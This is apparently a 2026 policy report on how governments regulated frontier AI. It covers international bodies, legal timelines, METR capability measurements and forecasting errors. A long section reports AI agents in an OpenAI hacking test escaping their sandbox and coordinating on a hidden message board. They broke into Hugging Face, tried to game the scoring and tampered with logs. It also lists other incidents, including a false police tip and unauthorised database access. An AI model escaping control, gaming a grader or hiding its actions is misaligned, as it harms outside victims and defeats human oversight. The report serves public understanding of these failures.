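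The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025, and the panel produced a preliminary report in July 2026. The panel is meant to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without prescribing policy, and it doesn't cover military AI. Companies don't have to give it information. It could still be useful if governments that distrust American or Chinese assessments accept its findings, but the United States voted against appointing its members.

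China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 (CGTN (2026)), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)), and Brazil, Serbia and Cuba (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Seven more countries signed two weeks later, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania (Fudan University (2026)).

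The ministry's summary of the agreement refers to "beneficial, safe and fair" AI but mentions no duties for developers. The organisation's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. Poorer countries have good reason to want free models they can run themselves, but supporting open models could also speed the spread of dangerous abilities.

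### Speed and legal form

| Measure | Legal form | Time from ChatGPT's release | Duty on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Ministry rules under existing laws | 8½ months to take effect | Pass a content test and file before launching a public service |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | 21 months to open for signature | None directly |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | 33 months to creation | None |
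| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Statute | 38 months to take effect | Assess and reduce risks and report to the ministry, if above the threshold |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty | 43 months to signature | None in the published summary |
| Manchester Compact | Political agreement | 48 months to be proposed | None yet |
| British frontier AI bill | Statute | Not introduced | None |

The fastest binding measure came from Chinese internet regulators, who already had the power to issue it. In the United States, the Commerce Department likewise used old export law to restrict Anthropic's models within days of their release. Both measures kept the original purpose of those powers, as Chinese regulators tested chatbots for forbidden content and American officials focused on foreign access. Neither power was designed to deal with a model that escapes its developer's control.

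Governments can write a statute for the new danger, but this takes longer. South Korea's law needed a vote, a decree and a grace period, and still no model met its threshold. International agreements can be quick if they require little. The Shanghai agreement went from proposal to signature in less than a year.

### Who could inspect a frontier developer

No international organisation can demand access to a frontier model. The network of national testing institutes relies on consent. The European Commission comes closest, because it acts for 27 countries and can inspect a model and fine its developer, but only if the developer offers the model in the EU.

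Nuclear inspection is the obvious comparison for international checks on AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors to nuclear sites, where they measure and seal uranium, because governments have signed agreements letting them in. Model weights are much easier to copy and hide than uranium, but the data centres used to train the largest models are hard to hide. AI inspectors might therefore start by checking how much computing power a company has used, then test the resulting models. These inspections would need the consent of the United States and China.

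According to Uuk, the EU is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes consent will be easier to get since the American midterm elections weakened Trump. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among governments but can't force them to comply. If the new board had only those powers, it could compare what governments learn about a model but would depend on them for access to the company.

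## How governments learned of AI incidents in 2026 and what they did

Few governments have inspectors inside AI companies, so they usually learn that a system has gone wrong only if somebody tells them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, is the best-documented case. The victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts of it, and California later sued, so the public record covers events from the first missed warning to the lawsuit.

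### What happened in July

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their safeguards, as testers usually do, and was running them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Some came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that customers could already use.

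Some agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently because they inferred that the company might hold material about the test. KQED noted that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company. About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board where agents left each other notes, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They took about 17,600 actions, a figure Fortune (2026) attributes to Hugging Face, and most failed.

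In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were after the test's solutions. Three outside investigators later found a slightly different motive. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), wrote that the agents worked out a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

People disagreed about how alarming this was. Another of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax", as Irwin reported. The agents' goal was narrow, and nothing published suggests they were pursuing more than a better score. But the incident is hard to dismiss as a hoax, because hundreds of agents worked together for days against an outside company before their developer noticed.

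| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service and takes it offline |
| 7 July | The cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI system and says it has told law enforcement |
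| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to link its agents to the attack, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face found the intruders within days and shut them out without knowing whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorts through security alerts. The company then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the hackers' commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its engineers instead used GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model that CAISI had assessed in June. Governments that worry about open models should probably consider that a defender needed one in an emergency.

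OpenAI had better information about its own agents and missed several chances to act on it. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June the on-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found and repaired a much more serious compromise, but incident managers did not yet understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says that monitoring it has since deployed would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the claim is easier to make after studying the attack.

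The two sides in the Californian lawsuit disagree about who discovered OpenAI's role. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, while OpenAI said in July that its security team had found the suspicious activity internally. OpenAI's timeline partly supports both. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the unidentified attacker had touched OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July was about agents that were attacking OpenAI's computers, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The two companies made the connection the next day, when they compared stolen credentials.

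### What the authorities heard, and from whom

Officials first learned of the breach when Hugging Face reported it as a crime, as a burglary victim would, but its report gave the police no information about the cause. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI came forward. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Criminal law is an awkward fit for this incident because the main federal hacking statute punishes people who break in intentionally.

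Accounts differ on whether the EU learned of the break-in before the public did. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 reported. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both accounts could be true, since members of Parliament don't see what companies tell the Commission in private. But OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so it could have given the Commission only about a day's notice.

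Under the AI Act's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Commission official was right, OpenAI's private notice was early enough. Nobody has said publicly whether a full written report followed within five days. OpenAI could still argue that the Act doesn't cover internal models, though the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens that defence. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier with a standard template. It has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

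California had a law, SB 53, and an official channel for reporting such incidents. Developers can file confidential reports of critical safety incidents with the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). But on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

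Snow may have been wrong, because the law's deception clause could apply. Sixteen days after he spoke, the outside investigators published their finding that agents had tried to tamper with logs. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but this one was designed to provoke hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought it "far from clear" whether the break-in would count under California's law or under the New York and Illinois laws, which had not yet taken effect. The reporting duty is badly drafted, because specialists can't tell whether it covers the most famous incident of the year.

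In late August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 4 September, the law's author, Scott Wiener, instead joined Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech in calling on AI companies to form a voluntary safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). The request was unusual for legislators who had spent years replacing voluntary promises with statutes, but legislation would have taken months.

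### Incidents that came out late

The Hugging Face case became public quickly because the victim was a technology company that watched its own systems closely and chose to publish. In May, OpenAI agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The wiki had no security team to raise the alarm, and the public learned of the takeover only on 4 September, when Reuters reported it along with the claim that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

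A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but refused to say when (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The public can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty, because neither the date it learned of the takeover nor the date it filed is public. The Commission could publish both dates without revealing anything useful to a hacker. Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

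More cases emerged in the autumn. Four nonprofits sued the AI companies, and their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, lists several of these cases and the press reports the nonprofits relied on.

| Incident | Developer | Date of press report |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library | OpenAI | 23 September |
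| Unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database | OpenAI | 23 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder | Anthropic | 12 October |
| Access to Georgia's vote-count data behind a paywall | Anthropic | 25 October |

Some victims were public bodies, so a government targeted by an AI agent could still have to wait for a developer to explain what had happened. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report such incidents.

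The full number of incidents is unknown. On 28 July OpenAI wrote of "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed passwords or keys on other services. By November it had admitted to California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may cover different kinds of incident, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. An agreed definition of a reportable incident would at least let officials compare totals across companies and years.

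### Who got to investigate

The most detailed independent account came from people with no legal powers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent Hjalmar Wijk, Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, who was on contract from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to work on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. On 26 August they published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which they stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

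They had better access than any government, but OpenAI set the terms. It limited the examination to 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings of May and June. Those warnings are known because OpenAI described them in its own report. A state investigator could have insisted that OpenAI explain why nobody acted on them.

State officials had less success when the attorneys general of 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the company used it only internally. The mistake is understandable in a press release, but the difference matters legally because some duties begin only when a model reaches the public.

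California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and at the end of September served OpenAI with a subpoena, a court-enforceable demand for evidence (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

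According to Uuk, by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, which matters because every other safeguard depends on developers noticing what their agents do. Four months after the break-in, these were still requests for information. Since August the Commission has also run a public complaint form and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Through either, it could learn of an incident before the company reports it, particularly when employees know about one that executives would prefer to keep quiet.

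### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, announcing the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The legal claims are fairly traditional. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

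The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested models in secure, constantly monitored environments, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted one violation for each customer a company misled. OpenAI has so many customers that penalties counted this way could far exceed a fine under SB 53.

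A public nuisance is something that endangers or disturbs a whole community, such as a factory that poisons the air. A court can order whoever is responsible to remove the danger, which would help the state because it wants to change how OpenAI tests models. Californian cities and counties used the doctrine successfully against makers of lead paint, but in 2021 a judge in the state rejected a nuisance case against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a few identifiable organisations and not the community. The state answers that any computer connected to the internet could be harmed next.

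Bonta's reasons for leaving SB 53 out of the caption have to be inferred. The state's own emergency office had said publicly that the hack was not reportable, which would have weakened a claim that OpenAI had failed to report it. He might instead have argued that OpenAI broke its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, but those may not be the same as the framework. Consumer and nuisance law is the safer choice because judges have applied it for decades.

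Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions.

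OpenAI has a point about being singled out, and it published more about the break-in than any law required. Punishing a company that discloses could lead its rivals to disclose less. But Bonta alleges that the company's earlier assurances were misleading, and its later openness about one attack doesn't answer that. Nor does it explain the company's response to the subpoenas, if Bonta has described it accurately. OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations in court.

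### The suit to stop development

Four days before California sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI had filed their own case in the same court, with lawyers including Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law and asked for an order to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). Two months earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued four of the same companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

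The nonprofits base much of their argument on the companies' own statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs ask how continuing can be a fair business practice if the companies believe this and admit that they can't reliably control their models.

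The question is rhetorically effective, but the legal claim is difficult. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property themselves. The state's Supreme Court has made that easier for organisations by letting them count staff time spent fighting the practice. A judge would still have to decide that an old consumer statute allows a single court to halt an industry based on forecasts. Bonta's narrower request, for safer testing at one company after a documented attack, seems much more likely to succeed.

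### Whether an earlier report would have helped

Only OpenAI acted quickly and decisively. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack, though no authority had ordered it to. The break-in had already happened by then, so to prevent it, a government would have needed to hear about the agents' earlier behaviour.

The state laws did not require OpenAI to report the activity behind the alert of 27 June, because they leave out near misses like that one. If they had covered it, the report would have been due on 12 July under California's 15-day deadline, in the middle of the attack. Under the 72-hour deadline in New York's and Illinois's laws, officials would have had it by 30 June, 11 days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

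Even a broader definition, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would have depended on OpenAI's staff to report the activity. They had looked at it and decided that it wasn't worth stopping a test, so they were unlikely to report it. The finding of 5 July was harder to dismiss, and a report within 72 hours would have arrived by 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. Officials would then have needed someone who understood what the report meant, and the power to make OpenAI keep its tests switched off. California's emergency office lacks that power, and the European Commission could not use its own until 2 August, almost three weeks after the attack ended.

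## How fast governments moved compared with the technology

The European Commission gained the power to restrict a model 1,341 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table below lists the main measures by the number of days since that release, with 30 November 2022 as day 0.

### Days since ChatGPT

| Measure | Date | Day |
|---|---|---|
| White House promises from seven companies | 21 July 2023 | 233 |
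| China's interim measures take effect | 15 August 2023 | 258 |
| Biden signs Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 334 |
| EU AI Act comes into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 976 |
| Newsom signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1,034 |
| SB 53 takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1,128 |
| Commission can enforce the EU model duties | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 |

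Promises, a presidential order and Chinese ministry rules all arrived within a year, but statutes took much longer. Developers in the EU had duties from day 976, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. So the first statutory duties on catastrophic risk that an authority could enforce began in California, on day 1,128.

Counting days from ChatGPT's release makes the EU look faster than it was, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act 588 days earlier, on 21 April 2021, and legislators already had a text to amend. California started later and lost a year when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 669 days after the release.

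### Counting in doublings

A day in 2023 and a day in 2026 count the same on this clock, although models improved a great deal in between. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, publishes a measure that can serve as a second clock. It times human experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then tests how often a model completes the same tasks. The model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete on half its attempts. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

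In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, and since 2024 every 89 days. If d is the number of days elapsed and D is the doubling time, the number of doublings is

n = d ÷ D,

and the horizon has grown by a factor of 2^n. For Biden's order, 334 ÷ 131 gives about 2.5 doublings, or roughly a sixfold increase in the length of tasks that models could complete.

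| Measure | Doublings if D = 196 | If D = 131 | If D = 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| China's measures take effect | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Order 14110 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| AI Act in force | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| EU model duties begin | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 |
| SB 53 signed | 5.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |
| SB 53 takes effect | 5.8 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| EU enforcement begins | 6.8 | 10.2 | 15.1 |

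In the last row, horizons grew about 115-fold, 1,200-fold or 34,000-fold before the Commission could act, depending on the doubling time. The middle column fits this period best. METR's estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days, so the 89-day pace can't have held throughout. The 89-day pace is a better guide to recent lags. For example, the year the EU spent with duties it could not enforce lasted 2.8 doublings at the middle rate and 4.1 at the 89-day rate.

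### How far to trust the second clock

The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, put the doubling time at about 4.3 months (131 days).

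But the doublings do not all represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the doublings before the AI Act came into force were probably the easier kind. Each doubling represented more progress by the time the EU's model duties and SB 53 arrived, so the table probably understates how far the technology got ahead of those later measures.

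METR's measure of AI progress also became less reliable in 2026. On 8 May METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few long tasks. By November METR's staff were describing the abilities most relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

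A more basic objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what models do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not change the number of doublings, but Naam found that the ratio rose between June and October 2026, which implies slower growth in practice. The gap matters a lot for predictions about jobs, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because breaking into a computer, like METR's tasks, is well defined and has a clear test of success.

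Other evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal research in October 2026 and concluded that its progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right and applies to time horizons, so that their doubling time fell from 131 days to about 65 at the start of November 2025, then EU enforcement began after 12.3 doublings instead of 10.2.

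### Lags after the two shocks of 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos in early April 2026. Three more developers signed testing agreements with CAISI about a month later, and Trump signed his voluntary testing order after about eight weeks. The first compulsory step, the export directive against Anthropic, followed ten days after that. This was fast, but the testing order became weaker along the way. CSIS notes that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had talked of releasing models only once they were "proven safe". The final order let companies choose whether to take part.

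The lags after the Hugging Face break-in are easier to misread. The table counts from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role.

| Step | Date | Days later | A response to the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act introduced | 23 July | 2 | Mostly not, since a draft dates from 4 June |
| EU enforcement powers begin | 2 August | 12 | No, legislators fixed the date in 2024 |
| White House accord | 29 September | 70 | Probably in part |
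| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 118 | Yes |
| Federal statute on frontier AI | None by 5 December | 137 so far | |

The bill came two days after the disclosure, but it was based on a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published 49 days earlier. Mythos had helped persuade Trahan, so April is a fairer starting point, which makes the lag about three and a half months. The break-in may have influenced the power to suspend a model, which first appeared in the July version.

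Governments can also look slow when a measure starts late for reasons unrelated to the event. The safest comparison uses steps that officials could only have begun afterwards, and California's lawsuit is the clearest example. The state took 118 days to file it, or 0.9 of a doubling at the middle rate and 1.3 at the faster one. A lawsuit only asks a court to act, and at the rate METR measured for 2024 and 2025, models would have gone through at least one more doubling before any court could rule.

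### Aeroplanes and the atomic bomb

Congress passed the first federal aviation law, the Air Commerce Act, in May 1926, more than 22 years (8,190 days) after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 381 days after the first nuclear test. By 5 December 2026, 1,466 days after ChatGPT's release, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. That wait was almost four times as long as the one for the atomic energy law and less than a fifth as long as the one for the aviation law.

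Congress looks slow on AI compared with its response to the atomic bomb, and quick compared with its response to the aeroplane. These comparisons also depend on the starting point. The aeroplane's timeline starts with an invention, the first flight, while AI's starts with a product, ChatGPT. Counting from June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, the EU's AI Act took seven years instead of 20 months.

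The politics were also very different, because the American government had built the bomb and could keep it by law, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. Early aircraft were dangerous mainly to the people in them, so the United States could tolerate a two-decade wait for safety rules. Neither delay shows how long a government can safely take to respond to a technology whose worst accidents might harm people everywhere.

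### Forecasts that ran slow

When lawmakers choose a start date for an AI law, they are implicitly guessing how capable models will be by then. Professional forecasters have mostly underestimated how capable models would become.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect whatever a leader promised in six months to take six to 18.

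| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
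| AI solving a major open mathematical problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most on the first two. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a midpoint between that trend and the older, slower one. Choosing between D = 196 and D = 89 involves the same uncertainty.

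Todd's scoring has limits. He chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd thinks his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may prove too high. The forecasters' errors were mostly about what models can do, which is what matters for dangers such as hacking.

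Specialists who follow AI daily also underestimated its pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months METR had estimated one at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that after METR's report on Anthropic, all of its contributors moved to expecting AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The contributor who expected such systems soonest had previously given them only an even chance of arriving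 before 2029.

When a forecast of AI progress is too slow, officials underestimate how much models will improve between the passing of a rule and its enforcement. The EU left 731 days between the AI Act's entry into force and the Commission's power to enforce the Act's duties for AI models. An official who expected horizons to keep doubling every 196 days, the old rate, would have planned for them to be about 13 times as long by the end of that period. The increase is nearly 50-fold if they double every 131 days, and about 300-fold if they double every 89 days. Illinois also left a long gap when its governor signed a law in July 2026 whose audits start 544 days later. Horizons will double about four times before the first audit if the 131-day rate continues, and about six times at the 89-day rate.

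On AI capabilities, officials would have done better to trust company executives than superforecasters, even though the executives had products to sell and superforecasters were the natural choice for neutral advice. That doesn't mean officials should now believe the executives or assume that forecasts will keep erring in the same direction. Todd says he corrected his main errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. A legislature can reduce its exposure to such errors by having duties start when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, rather than on a date chosen years before.

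## Arguments for optimism and for pessimism from this record

Nine years before ChatGPT, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (Muehlhauser, 2013) laid out an argument for hope that "elites", meaning the world's political and business leaders, would handle the creation of human-level AI well without any special effort. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, did not accept the argument. He credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman.

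On this argument, AI will probably show visible signs before it becomes dangerous, because performance in most fields improves smoothly. Leaders who see the signs will probably take safety measures, as they did for asteroids. Those measures should work because leaders can find good advisers by rough markers such as Nobel Prizes, and early AI systems can help make later ones safe.

Muehlhauser objected to every step. He thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning and that their measures would probably be insufficient. He also thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI would arrive without visible signals. In *Elites and AI*, a follow-up from June 2013, his overall answer was "probably not".

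Government behaviour since 2022 is the first substantial evidence on his question. There have been plenty of signals, so a lack of them looks like less of a worry, although OpenAI's staff saw some of the most important ones weeks before any official did. Leaders also took measures, and the dispute is over whether these are a good guide to what governments would do if AI became much more dangerous.

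### What optimists can point to

Serious safety rules in other industries have usually followed deaths. In 1937 a medicine that an American company had dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. By contrast, the EU, California and South Korea had all put legal duties on developers of the most powerful AI models by January 2026, though no AI catastrophe had happened. This supports Shulman's argument that visible signals lead to safety measures.

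But most of these measures demanded little, because they mainly required documents that the leading developers already wrote. A government that accepts such measures early may still refuse more demanding ones later. Shulman's argument partly answers this concern, because it holds that self-interest favours reducing AI risk in a way it may not favour cutting carbon emissions. Much of the damage from one country's emissions falls on foreigners and future generations, while an AI system that nobody can stop would threaten the leaders who allowed it. Self-interest will motivate leaders only if they believe in the danger, and in September 2026 President Trump was still calling it a hoax.

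Optimists can also argue that officials responded more strongly as the evidence got stronger. Laura Caroli, who wrote the CSIS study of state and international rules, thinks the Trump administration remains firmly deregulatory but that its resistance to regulation has limits, which show when a model crosses a threshold that voluntary frameworks did not anticipate. If she is right, more alarming models should lead to stronger measures.

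The weakness of this argument is that the administration responded mainly to one ability, hacking. Security agencies have dealt with hackers for decades and already had powers and staff to use against them. The Hugging Face break-in was evidence about loss of control, and the federal government responded with a voluntary accord, a committee and a reporting demand that carried no penalties. Officials may respond in proportion to the evidence only when the danger resembles one they already know.

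Optimists can also cite Caroli's comparison of nine frameworks, which found the same four duties in all of them: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. Agreement among governments with different politics is some reason to think the rules are sensible, and it makes the next law easier to write.

This convergence would be a stronger reason if the nine were independent. Six are American state bills, of which three never became law and the other three share much of their wording. The seventh is a proposal by Anthropic, and the eighth is the set of promises that companies made at Seoul. The ninth is the EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, and its drafters could also draw on the companies' frameworks. The nine do converge, but this mainly shows that governments could agree on what the companies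 were already doing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees that influence as good news. He calls his company's strategy a "race to the top", in which a developer raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange in which Amodei defended the strategy against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of Mythos and support for SB 53, which he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger. He also said the strategy works far better if the company is at the frontier.

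A company that must stay in front to set a good example cannot slow down alone without giving up its reason for building the technology. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause and its comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the comment could have been handled better and defended the change to the pledge as necessary flexibility. So far the race has done more to raise standards for paperwork and testing than to restrain companies.

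### What pessimists can point to

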